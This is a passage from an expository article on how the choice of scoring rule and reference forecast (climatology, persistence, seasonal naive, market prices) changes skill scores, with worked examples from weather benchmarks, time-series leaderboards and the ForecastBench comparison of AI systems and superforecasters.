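where r and s are the probabilities that the forecast and the reference gave to the actual outcome, and γ is a number above 1 that the evaluator chooses. The formula looks forbidding, but two cases are familiar. As γ approaches 1, it becomes ln(r/s), the log difference. At γ = 2, it simplifies to

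[(q − o)² − (p − o)²] / (2q(1 − q)),

which is the Brier difference divided by twice the Brier score the reference would expect if it were right. The pseudospherical family is the other one with a baseline. At γ = 2 its reward is

(r/s) / √(p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q)) − 1.

The table applies all three rules to the forecaster who believes 30% when the reference is 20%.

| Forecast p | Expected Winkler score | Expected power score, γ = 2 | Expected pseudospherical score, γ = 2 |
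|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | −1.626 | −0.203 | −0.183 |
| 10% | −0.750 | −0.094 | −0.090 |
| 20% (the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **30%** (the belief) | **+0.016** | **+0.031** | **+0.031** |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | +0.006 |

The report of 2.6%, which was best under the single-question ratio, is now the worst in the table.

These rules give questions unequal weight. Under the power rule with γ = 2, a Brier improvement of a given size counts about 25 times as much when the reference is 1% as when it is 50%. Merkle and Steyvers observe that the baseline does not affect rankings at γ = 2, but that holds only when every question has the same baseline. When the reference is a market price, the baseline varies by question, and a few questions with prices near 0 or 100% could decide the ranking.

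Merkle and Steyvers also found that the choice of proper rule can change how hard the consensus is to beat. They compared 624 people who had forecast world events with the average forecast on the questions each person had chosen. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333 under an asymmetric proper rule that heavily penalises low probabilities for events that then happen. The people and their forecasts were the same in both comparisons. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but was penalised when something did. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend the asymmetric rule, which barely distinguishes between forecasts above 70%.

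Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a proper score which averages over separate yes/no questions cannot give every constant forecast the same expected score. Where it rains on 20% of days, always forecasting 20% and always forecasting 40% are equally uninformative, but any strictly proper score ranks the 20% forecast higher. A skill score of zero therefore means only that a forecaster matched the score of one particular reference, and a forecaster with real information can score below zero if their forecasts are poorly calibrated.

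### The Brier Index

ForecastBench's headline measure since 2026, the Brier Index, also applies a nonlinear step to a proper score, though it does not divide by a reference:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%, while the best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9%. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who forecasts 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of 51%.

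The index for a single question depends only on the gap between forecast and outcome, so the AI that believes 70% has an expected index of 58 if it reports 70%, and 70 if it reports 100%. In their correction of 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues argued that this incentive to misreport shrinks as the number of questions grows. They showed that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is about 72%. The square root encourages exaggerated confidence in whichever outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, whereas the ratio skill score encourages shifting reports towards the outcome to which the reference gives the higher probability. Pooling questions weakens both effects because the average varies less before the nonlinear step is applied.

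The mistake left ForecastBench's ranking unchanged because the index takes the square root only after averaging the scores on hundreds of questions. If it had taken the root of each question's score before averaging, it would have ranked models by average absolute error instead.

The nonlinear step still changed one result, the projected date when the best models match superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' progress and extended it to the superforecasters' level. For the same forecasts, the line reached that level in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index. They attribute the difference to the fitting method, since a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

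## How the choice of reference decides who looks skilful in weather and time-series forecasting

Meteorologists have long scored forecasts against simple references, usually climatology or persistence. The same forecasts can look skilful against one reference and unskilful against another.

### Climatology, persistence and their mix

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, used mean squared error to compare these two references with a third, the best weighted mix of both. Suppose the temperature varies around a fixed average with a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between today's departure from the average and the departure on the target day. The expected squared error is then 1 for climatology, 2(1 − r) for persistence and 1 − r² for the best mix.

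- Climatology forecasts the average and has an error of 1.
- Persistence forecasts today's value and has an error of 2(1 − r).
- The mix forecasts the average plus r times today's departure, and has an error of 1 − r².

If today is 4 degrees warmer than average and r is 0.5, the mix forecasts a temperature 2 degrees above average. Persistence beats climatology only when r is above 0.5, which usually means a short lead time. The mix beats both whenever r is between 0 and 1. The table gives the ratio skill scores of three imaginary forecasts.

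| r | Forecast's error | Skill against climatology | Skill against persistence | Skill against the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.44 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | +0.62 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

The last forecast removes 62% of climatology's error, yet it is worse than a formula with a single coefficient.

Murphy wrote that meteorologists generally agreed on using the most accurate simple method as the reference. A less accurate reference inflates every skill score. Meteorologists had known for about 30 years that a weighted average of climatology and persistence was more accurate than either alone, but this had barely affected their practice. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted this average as the reference.

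Economists have had a similar problem with oil prices. They usually score forecasts of next month's average price against a reference of "no change" from this month's average. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) points out that if daily price changes are unpredictable, the latest daily price is the best forecast, because this month's average includes prices that are weeks out of date. For averaged data of this kind, using the latest price can in theory improve accuracy by as much as 45%, so a forecaster could beat the usual reference just by looking up today's price.

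### Places with different climates

Climatology can also give misleading results when an evaluator combines forecasts from many places. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing the local climate. Daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, and average +α on the first and −α on the second. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Each island's forecasts are random draws from its own climate, so their skill should be zero.

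The conventional calculation pools the two islands and uses the overall frequency of the event, 50%, as the reference. If α is 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. The local forecasts contain no information about the weather on any particular day, but their average Brier score is about 0.13 and the reference's is 0.25, which gives a skill of about 0.47. If α is 2, the skill is about 0.91.

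Hamill and Juras accept that forecasts can be scored against a climatology for the whole planet, but say that this leads to false conclusions, even though the forecasts really are better than that reference. Such scoring also hides real differences between forecasters. When α is 2, even a perfect forecaster scores only 0.09 more than one who knows only the local climate.

Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over 25 winters in the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct rain forecasts beyond those expected by chance, as a share of all cases in which rain was forecast or fell. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the data, but about 0.28 when they grouped places by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

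Part of that gap arises because pooling gives more weight to places where the event is common, which were also the places where these forecasts did best. An example in Hamill and Juras's slides shows how strong this weighting can be. The forecast gives a 5% chance of rain at two places, and both stay dry. Climatology is 5% at the first and 25% at the second, so the skill scores are 0 and 0.96. The average is 0.48, but the pooled score is 0.92, because the reference's error is far larger at the second place.

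Using each place's own climatology removes the false skill but not the uneven weighting. Averaging skill scores calculated separately for each group removes both, though each group then needs enough forecasts to keep the incentive to hedge that the ratio creates small. Evaluators can also define the event locally, such as a temperature in the top fifth of the local record, so that it is equally frequent everywhere. Hamill and Juras also advise evaluators to score a climatological forecast first and check that it gets zero.

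### When zero is the wrong pass mark

In a 2004 paper cited by Hamill and Juras, Simon Mason argued that climatology is a harsh reference because any forecast that varies without good reason has a negative expected score.

Suppose a forecast departs from climatology by d, and the actual frequency of the event moves in the same direction by a fraction k of that departure. The expected Brier difference from climatology is then

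(2k − 1)d².

If a forecast departs from the reference by d, and the justified departure is e = kd, its expected Brier score is better than the reference's by d(2e − d). This is positive only if k is above one half. For example, if it rains on 20% of days, the reference forecast is always 20%. A forecaster says 10% on half the days and 30% on the rest, and it rains on 17% and 23% of those days respectively. Then k is 0.3 and the skill score is −0.025. The forecaster can tell wetter days from drier ones but overstates the difference. Forecasts of 17% and 23% would have scored slightly above zero.

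Mason considered a reference made of random forecasts with the same spread as the forecaster's own. The rain forecaster would score above zero against it, as would anyone who gave higher probabilities on days when rain was more frequent. But a score that uses this reference is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who exaggerates also makes the random forecasts worse. Climatology is therefore the better reference for rewarding honest forecasts, though a forecaster who scores below zero against it may still have information.

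### A climate that changes

A skill score of zero can also be too easy to beat. Suppose a place has warmed by half a standard deviation since the period that defines its climatology. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, weeks as warm as the warmest fifth in that period now occur 37% of the time. Someone who forecasts 37% every week, with no knowledge of the weather, has a Brier skill score of about 0.11 against a reference forecast of 20%.

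*Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation* (Smith, Suckling and colleagues, 2015) compared forecasts of global average temperature up to ten years ahead with two kinds of climatology. The static one used the range of temperatures between 1960 and 2009. The dynamic one followed the trend by starting from the latest temperature and adding the changes that had occurred over periods of the same length as the forecast.

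The dynamic climatology easily beat the static one, so beating the static one is weak evidence that a climate model is useful. The UK Met Office's HadCM3 model beat both. It gave about 70% more probability than the dynamic climatology to the actual temperature one year ahead, and about 40% more at longer lead times. The comparison somewhat favoured HadCM3, because its simulations included information about volcanic eruptions that nobody would have had in advance. In an earlier test, another model, HadGEM2, did not beat the dynamic climatology.

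Climatology can become harder to beat. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), on forecasts of when the Indian monsoon begins, reports that climatology's average penalty was about 0.75 in 2004–2021 but about 0.5 in the recent test period. A model with the same accuracy in both periods would have looked less skilful in the second.

### AI weather models and the AI Weather Quest

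AI weather models forecast well up to about two weeks ahead but get worse quickly after that. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), models designed for ordinary weather forecasts often do worse than climatology after about ten days on the ChaosBench benchmark.

Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, attribute this largely to training. Most such models learn to reproduce the whole state of the atmosphere, including details that nobody can predict weeks ahead, and their long-range forecasts become smooth maps with little skill over climatology. Squared error favours these maps because the best forecast of an unpredictable quantity is its average. They instead trained their model to predict a compressed representation of future weeks, hoping the representation would keep only what was predictable.

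The main public test of forecasts three and four weeks ahead is the AI Weather Quest, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run since August 2025. Teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* divides the past 20 years of values at each place into five equally common ranges, and teams give a probability for each range. The reference forecast gives each range 20%.

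The Quest uses the ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one. ECMWF then calculates a ratio skill score from the totals over all places and weeks. Since each fifth is defined locally, a forecaster gets no credit for knowing that deserts are hotter than tundra, and a forecast that gives every fifth a 20% chance scores exactly zero.

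A forecaster can still beat this reference without knowing anything specific to the coming weeks. If a place has warmed by a fifth of a standard deviation relative to the 20-year record, a forecaster who knows only that would score about 0.02. To exclude such gains, Dong and Mengaldo removed the linear temperature trend from both the forecasts and the observations. Six weeks ahead, their model then scored 0.043 and ECMWF's physics-based model 0.031, so a gain of 0.02 from warming would have been large in comparison.

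Removing trends can change the result. When Dong and Mengaldo also removed trends from pressure and rainfall, the scores shifted in favour of their own model, mainly because ECMWF's scores fell. They attributed this to noise in the estimated rainfall trends and left these scores out of their main results.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both lead times between September and November 2025, the first season, and seven did so between December and February, the second. The leader, MicroDuet, uses machine learning to correct the forecasts of ECMWF's physics-based model, and it significantly outperformed that model on every variable. The best system that did not use a physics-based forecast showed few significant improvements on ECMWF's model except for rainfall. Several AI systems therefore look skilful when the reference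 is climatology, but very few do when it is the best existing forecast.

In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) describe ECMWF's own AI entry in the Quest. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it was narrowly ahead of the physics-based model on average but behind it on temperature. They caution that some of its rainfall gains were in very dry regions, where the reference forecast's tiny error can inflate relative skill. The Quest excludes only places where even the wettest fifth has no rain.

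The number of models scoring above climatology kept growing during 2026, and ECMWF's newsletter presented this as a sign that the Quest encourages model development. A more detailed analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that much of the growth came from new entrants, while the number of established models above climatology stayed fairly stable. Scores were also especially high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, a shift in Pacific sea temperatures that affects weather worldwide, and during recent heatwaves. This is partly because the reference's penalty is 1.2 when a week falls in the warmest or coldest fifth but only 0.4 when it falls in the middle fifth, so widespread extremes leave more room for a large gain.

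A system optimised for this score should stay close to 20% unless it has good evidence, because it loses to climatology if it moves more than twice as far from 20% as the evidence justifies. Staying close to 20% is an honest response to uncertainty rather than strategic herding. It is also safe, since a team that submitted 20% for everything would have scored zero and would probably have reached the top ten in both of the first two seasons.

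ECMWF plans to add an average of the data-driven models to the leaderboard, which would give teams a reference that is harder to beat. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models, already uses several references. The main one is the median score of existing climate models, and the benchmark reports climatology separately as the minimum, which indicates no skill.

### The seasonal naive forecast in time-series benchmarks

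Time-series foundation models are pretrained on many data series, such as electricity use or shop sales, and can then forecast new series without further training. Their usual reference is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the value at the same hour yesterday for hourly electricity use.

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, divides a model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. One of its two error measures is the continuous ranked probability score, which combines the Brier scores at every possible threshold. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that TimesFM-3.0 leads the models that forecast without extra training, with a score of 0.4557, or 54% less error than the reference. If the reference had made half the error on every task, the same forecasts would have scored 0.91, an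 improvement of only 9%.

That change would not have altered the ranking. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) chose the geometric mean partly for this reason in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks. Its skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. The logarithm of a ratio is the logarithm of the model's error minus that of the reference's error, so when these are averaged over tasks, the reference contributes the same amount to every model's total, as it does with a difference score. An ordinary average of ratios doesn't have this property. In the example below, model X has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and model Y has errors of 2 and 3.

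| Reference's errors on the two tasks | Average ratio, X | Average ratio, Y | Geometric mean, X | Geometric mean, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | **1.00** | 1.38 | **1.00** | 1.22 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.13 | **1.75** | **1.00** | 1.22 |

With the ordinary average, X wins against the first reference and Y against the second. With the geometric mean, X wins against both. The geometric mean is guaranteed to give the same ranking for any reference only if every ratio stays between 0.01 and 100, the limits at which fev-bench clips them.

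Changing the reference affects how impressive these models look more than how they rank. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same skill score as fev-bench but with the last observed value as its reference, so the same percentage means different things on the two benchmarks.

Larger changes in ranking come from how evaluators combine errors. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compared rankings based on errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast with rankings based on another scaled error, and found rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. *Learning to forecast* (2022) describes a student contest whose official ranking summed each forecaster's ranks over 15 categories. The forecaster who came second on that ranking came first when the organisers added up raw scores.

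*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a company with 1,887 business customers. The company's existing method ranked second of 19 when scored on total demand, but 23rd of 25 when scored on each customer separately. A pooled score and an average of separate scores measure different things, as in Hamill and Juras's rainfall example, and the naive reference did not cause this reversal.

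The geometric mean also affects which improvements are worth making. Halving the error ratio on a task raises the score by the same amount whether the task was easy or hard, so very accurate forecasts of predictable series can raise the score considerably. A model with half the reference's error on all 100 fev-bench tasks has a skill score of 50%. Cutting its error on one task to 1% of the reference's raises the score to 51.9%. For comparison, *$t_0$* reports that its newer model, which would rank third, is 2.0 points behind the leader.

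Few real series are that predictable, but a model that saw the answers during training could reach such accuracy. Shchur and colleagues rely on contributors to report any overlap between training data and the benchmark, and they consider automatic detection an open research problem. When a model fails to produce a forecast for a task, they assign it the seasonal naive forecast's error. A failure therefore counts as a tie with the reference and scores better than a forecast with a larger error.

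## The market price as reference for AI forecasters

Climatology and the seasonal naive forecast use only past data. A market price is usually a much stronger reference, because traders move it when news arrives. But a forecaster can easily copy the price and earn a good score without doing any forecasting. ForecastBench is well suited to studying this problem, because it shows forecasters one price, scores them against a later one and publishes their forecasts.

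### Two types of question and two prices

Each ForecastBench round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data on subjects such as share prices, inflation and political violence. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its 30-day average for the previous year. For each dataset question, forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates. The market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The overall score gives the two types equal weight.

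Only the market questions have a price. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgement about one-off events, while language models have a natural advantage in looking up data and working out base rates.

ForecastBench records each market's price when it compiles the questions, ten days before the forecasts are due. On its main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, models receive this price in their prompts and may use any tools. On the baseline leaderboard, they have neither the price nor tools. Tournament scoring uses the price on the due date as the reference q, so q is newer than the price in the prompt. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so ten days of news improved the score by about 0.008.

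### How the difficulty adjustment works

ForecastBench's general way of adjusting for question difficulty is two-way fixed effects, which estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question.

Suppose model A scores 0.05 on an easy question and 0.20 on a second one. Model B scores 0.15 on the second question and 0.30 on a hard one. B's average is 0.225, worse than A's 0.125. But B did better by 0.05 on the only question they both answered, so the method rates B 0.05 better and treats B's worse average as the result of harder questions. The method can also compare forecasters who share no questions by linking them through others who overlap with both, though each link adds uncertainty.

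For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, ForecastBench takes the market's own Brier score on the due date as the difficulty of the question:

Adjusted score = (p − o)² − (q − o)².

This is the Brier difference with its sign reversed, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Subtracting the market's score can change the ranking here because forecasters don't all answer the same questions. The Institute told Dominus that tournament systems have tools, which makes the due-date price a fair reference for them. Baseline models don't have tools, so their market questions get fixed effects instead.

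The Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. According to Dominus, who quotes the Institute's methodology report, the rank correlation with true skill was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a form of the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The raw score's low correlation is unsurprising when forecasters face questions of unequal difficulty.

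On real data, the adjustment for market questions is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market does not depend on the question's difficulty, as measured by the market's Brier score. Dominus found that when the market's score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's whole score therefore overcorrects, which makes forecasters with harder questions look better than they should. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%. The spread between the most and least favourable groups of questions was 0.035 for the average forecaster and 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries. The superforecasters did not benefit from this, since correcting for their mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

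### What a copier would score

To get its published market score, ForecastBench adds a constant C, the average difficulty of the market questions, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

Market index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100.

In August 2026, C was 0.0769. A forecaster that submitted the due-date price on every question would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. One that submitted the price in its prompt would do slightly worse, because that price is ten days older. Dominus calls these two forecasters' scores copier lines.

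| Forecaster, August 2026 | Adjusted score | Market index |
|---|---|---|
| Copier of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

On market questions, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than the first copier, and 239 scored no better than the second. Dominus thinks a copier could not have achieved the second score, because nobody was shown the due-date price. But a system with web access can look up the current price, and Bastani and colleagues pointed out that models would do better to copy that one. A program that did only this would have matched or beaten 88% of the entries.

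The Institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Across 30 pairs of runs, Dominus found a median gain of 15.7 index points from seeing the price. Without the price, the models scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, nearly three points less than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

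Models that are not shown the market price look better when the reference is weaker. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecast that used the overall frequency of "yes" as the probability for every question. Li and colleagues did not score the market prices, but the ForecastBench results suggest that the models would have scored worse than the prices.

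The market index is also hard to compare between dates. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score has barely changed, but their index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because C rose by 37%. A change in C also changes the ratio between scores that include it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* described superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions. It printed the scores as 0.40 and 0.59, evidently meaning 0.040 and 0.059, and both include C. With August's C, the same difference would have made the AI's error only about 30% larger than the superforecasters'.

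### Whether anyone beats the price

Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average varied. Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

The adjusted score compares the 442 with a newer price than the one they were shown. A model that copied the price in its prompt would score 0.0076 worse than the newer price on average. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw, though Dominus describes them as doing worse than it.

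Two entries came close to beating the market. Without the correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecaster median. Dominus defends using the uncorrected figures on the grounds that other people singled out both entries before the test. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, presumably on many of the same forecasts. Picking the best of hundreds of entries and then testing it produces low p-values by chance.

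### The parity claim and Good Judgment's objections

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters rather than with the market. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI systems on the tournament leaderboard and was the first from a named team to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The Institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as superforecasters overall. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

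These p-values mean that the data did not rule out equal accuracy, but the test had little power to detect a difference. On market questions, Dominus's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for Cassi and about the same for the superforecasters, who had only 57 resolved questions. Because the two answered different questions, a gap between them would have to be at least about 0.024 to be significant, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market. The Institute warned that the intervals overlapped substantially and that its extrapolation from 2024 was becoming less reliable.

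Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared eight days later. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. It objected that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with a human score fixed in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and updated little, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss questions in teams, which was more accurate in the experiments it cites. The human score is the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it includes the benefit of pooling but not of discussion.

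The Institute had already acknowledged that the human forecasts were old and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results from it had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and he still linked to the July post for ForecastBench.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgement. Forecasting two of the Institute's examples, whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depends heavily on sports and climate databases. Traders have the same databases, so the market price is still hard to beat on such questions. But if AI systems use the databases better than people do, the questions favour AI in a comparison with superforecasters.

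Finally, Good Judgment asked whether the top systems were forecasting or repackaging market prices. Cassi's score cannot come from copying alone, since its index is 4.3 points above that of a forecaster that copies the due-date price. It could come from starting with the current price and adjusting it when there is good reason, which is a sensible way to forecast.

Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. The AI system was about as accurate as the market, and it wrote in its explanation for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market, and gives the example of the September 2025 rate cut, which they forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. This example is weak evidence, because a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the event happens.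 Certainty improved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.01, and their score would have been 0.15 worse than the market's if the Fed had not cut.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts with a price more directly. Superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the election had an average Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, if the Democrat won the undecided Alaska race. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. About three-quarters of the superforecasters' lead in the first case comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they gave the Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did and the Democrats won. A single national swing could explain all three results, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

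Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten AI bots by a large margin. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its results up to May 2026, made the same point and expressed doubt about claims of parity based on questions that had already been resolved. Metaculus's later results have weakened this argument. The professionals' lead over the best bots was 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and Wilson put it at 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer.

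In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) reverses his view of a year earlier and now considers AI agents close to top human performance. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he cautions that recent tournament successes are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

### Information beyond the price

A forecaster can score worse than the price and still know something that traders don't. Suppose the price is 50% on every question. An AI forecasts 90% on half of the questions, where the events happen 70% of the time, and 10% on the rest, where they happen 30% of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.25, the same as the price's, and its log score is worse. Yet someone who corrected the AI's forecasts for overconfidence could forecast 70% and 30% and get an average Brier score of 0.21, better than anyone could expect from knowing only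 the price.

Vaticinus Research measured this added information in two steps. It first fitted a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price alone. It then added the AI's forecast:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(q/(1 − q)) + γ ln(p/(1 − p)),

where P is the fitted probability and α, β and γ are coefficients estimated from the resolved questions. The added information is the average log score of the second regression minus that of the first. In the example it is 0.082 nats, a nat being the unit of the log score when the logarithm is natural. A forecaster that always copies the price adds exactly zero, because the third term only repeats the second.

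An extra coefficient improves the fit even when the forecasts are pure noise. This spurious gain averages 1/(2N) nats for N questions, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. Recent ForecastBench rounds have fewer resolved questions, so newer models look better than they are without a correction. Vaticinus Research subtracted the expected spurious gain for both models and people.

The results cover 342 combinations of model and prompt over 25 rounds, from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. On average, a forecast added 0.0012 nats to the price, which means that combining the two raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models added no more than older ones, and the trend was slightly downward. In the July 2024 round, the only one with published human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats each, which raises that probability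 by about 10%. When Vaticinus Research scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. The confidence interval for the gap was very wide, from 0.004 to 0.177.

Differences in access to news probably exaggerate this gap. Vaticinus Research gives the market price a Brier score of 0.131 on the 56 questions, while Dominus gives the due-date price 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The scores probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the price from ten days earlier. If so, part of the superforecasters' advantage over the price came from news that had reached the market by the time they answered. Their median forecast beat the price by 0.044 in the first analysis and 0.017 in the second. Most of the models worked from simple prompts and could not search for news.

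The near-zero figure applies only to models with simple prompts, and systems built to do research may differ. The systems that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench added 0.0040 nats on average. Vaticinus Research treats this only as a hint that research adds information, because the average drops to almost zero without the best single round. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. Rankings from two random halves of the questions had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

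### An AI system that searches

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a research system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), that seems to add something to the market price. BLF has a language model search the web in up to ten steps. After each step, the model rewrites a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. BLF makes five separate attempts at each question, averages the resulting probabilities and corrects the average for systematic over- or underconfidence.

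Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of them market questions. BLF had the market price in its prompt and scored 85.2 on the market questions, against 81.5 for the price alone, a statistically significant difference of 3.7 points. The scores of four leading rivals, including Cassi's system of the time, did not differ significantly from the price's score. In a later version of the paper, BLF's lead on market questions falls to 2.3 points and is not significant. Its 3.4-point lead across all questions remains significant. For dataset questions, the reference is a simple base rate.

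Removing the price from BLF's prompt is more informative. Before the final correction, BLF scored 77.1 on market questions without the price and 84.2 with it. It therefore did worse than the price when it couldn't see it, but better when it could. This is what we would expect if BLF had information that the market lacked, but the evidence is not conclusive, because there were only 200 market questions and the lead shrank in revision.

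The questions had already been resolved when BLF answered them, so the test depended on keeping later information out of its searches. Murphy used four filters, and an audit put the remaining leakage at about 1.5%. Even a small leak could matter, since deliberately allowing searches past the deadline raised BLF's score on market questions to about 91. If the price in the test was also ten days old, BLF may have benefited from more recent news, as the superforecasters probably did.

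### Where the market is unsure

Market prices are harder to beat at some times than at others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, at five points between opening and closing. It withheld the price and ran every model with and without web search. The figures here are for models with search, scored with the ratio skill score against the market price at the time of each forecast.

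Just after a market opened, four of the ten models beat the price. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a skill score of +0.17. Just before closing, all ten did far worse than the price, scoring from −0.73 to −1.74. Seven models beat the price when it was between 40% and 60%, where Claude scored +0.30, but all ten did much worse than it when it was within ten points of 0% or 100%. Over all markets and times, no model beat the price, though Claude came close at −0.07.

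The ratio exaggerates this contrast. A Brier score 0.015 worse than the market's gives a skill score of −0.06 if the market's score is 0.25, but −0.75 if it is 0.02. The change of sign in these data is still real, because dividing by the market's score cannot change whether a forecast scored better or worse than the market.

The same pattern holds for large disagreements. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, it scored better than the price in 81% of the 68 cases where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where the price was close to 0 or 100%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a system should learn when to make its own forecast and when to submit the price. That would make sense on ForecastBench too, where half of the market questions have prices close to 0 or 100%.

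Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the forecasts are not independent, since up to five concern the same market and share its outcome. Many of the markets were also small, with a median trading volume of $35,000. A model that beats the price in a thinly traded market just after it opens may not beat the price in a heavily traded market.

### Why a forecast stays near the price

On ForecastBench, several of the strongest entries often submit forecasts very close to a market price. Dominus found that one anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of a price on 67% of its forecasts, and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. As with GPT-4.5, we cannot tell from the forecasts alone whether these systems copied a price or judged it to be right, and the teams have not published their prompts.

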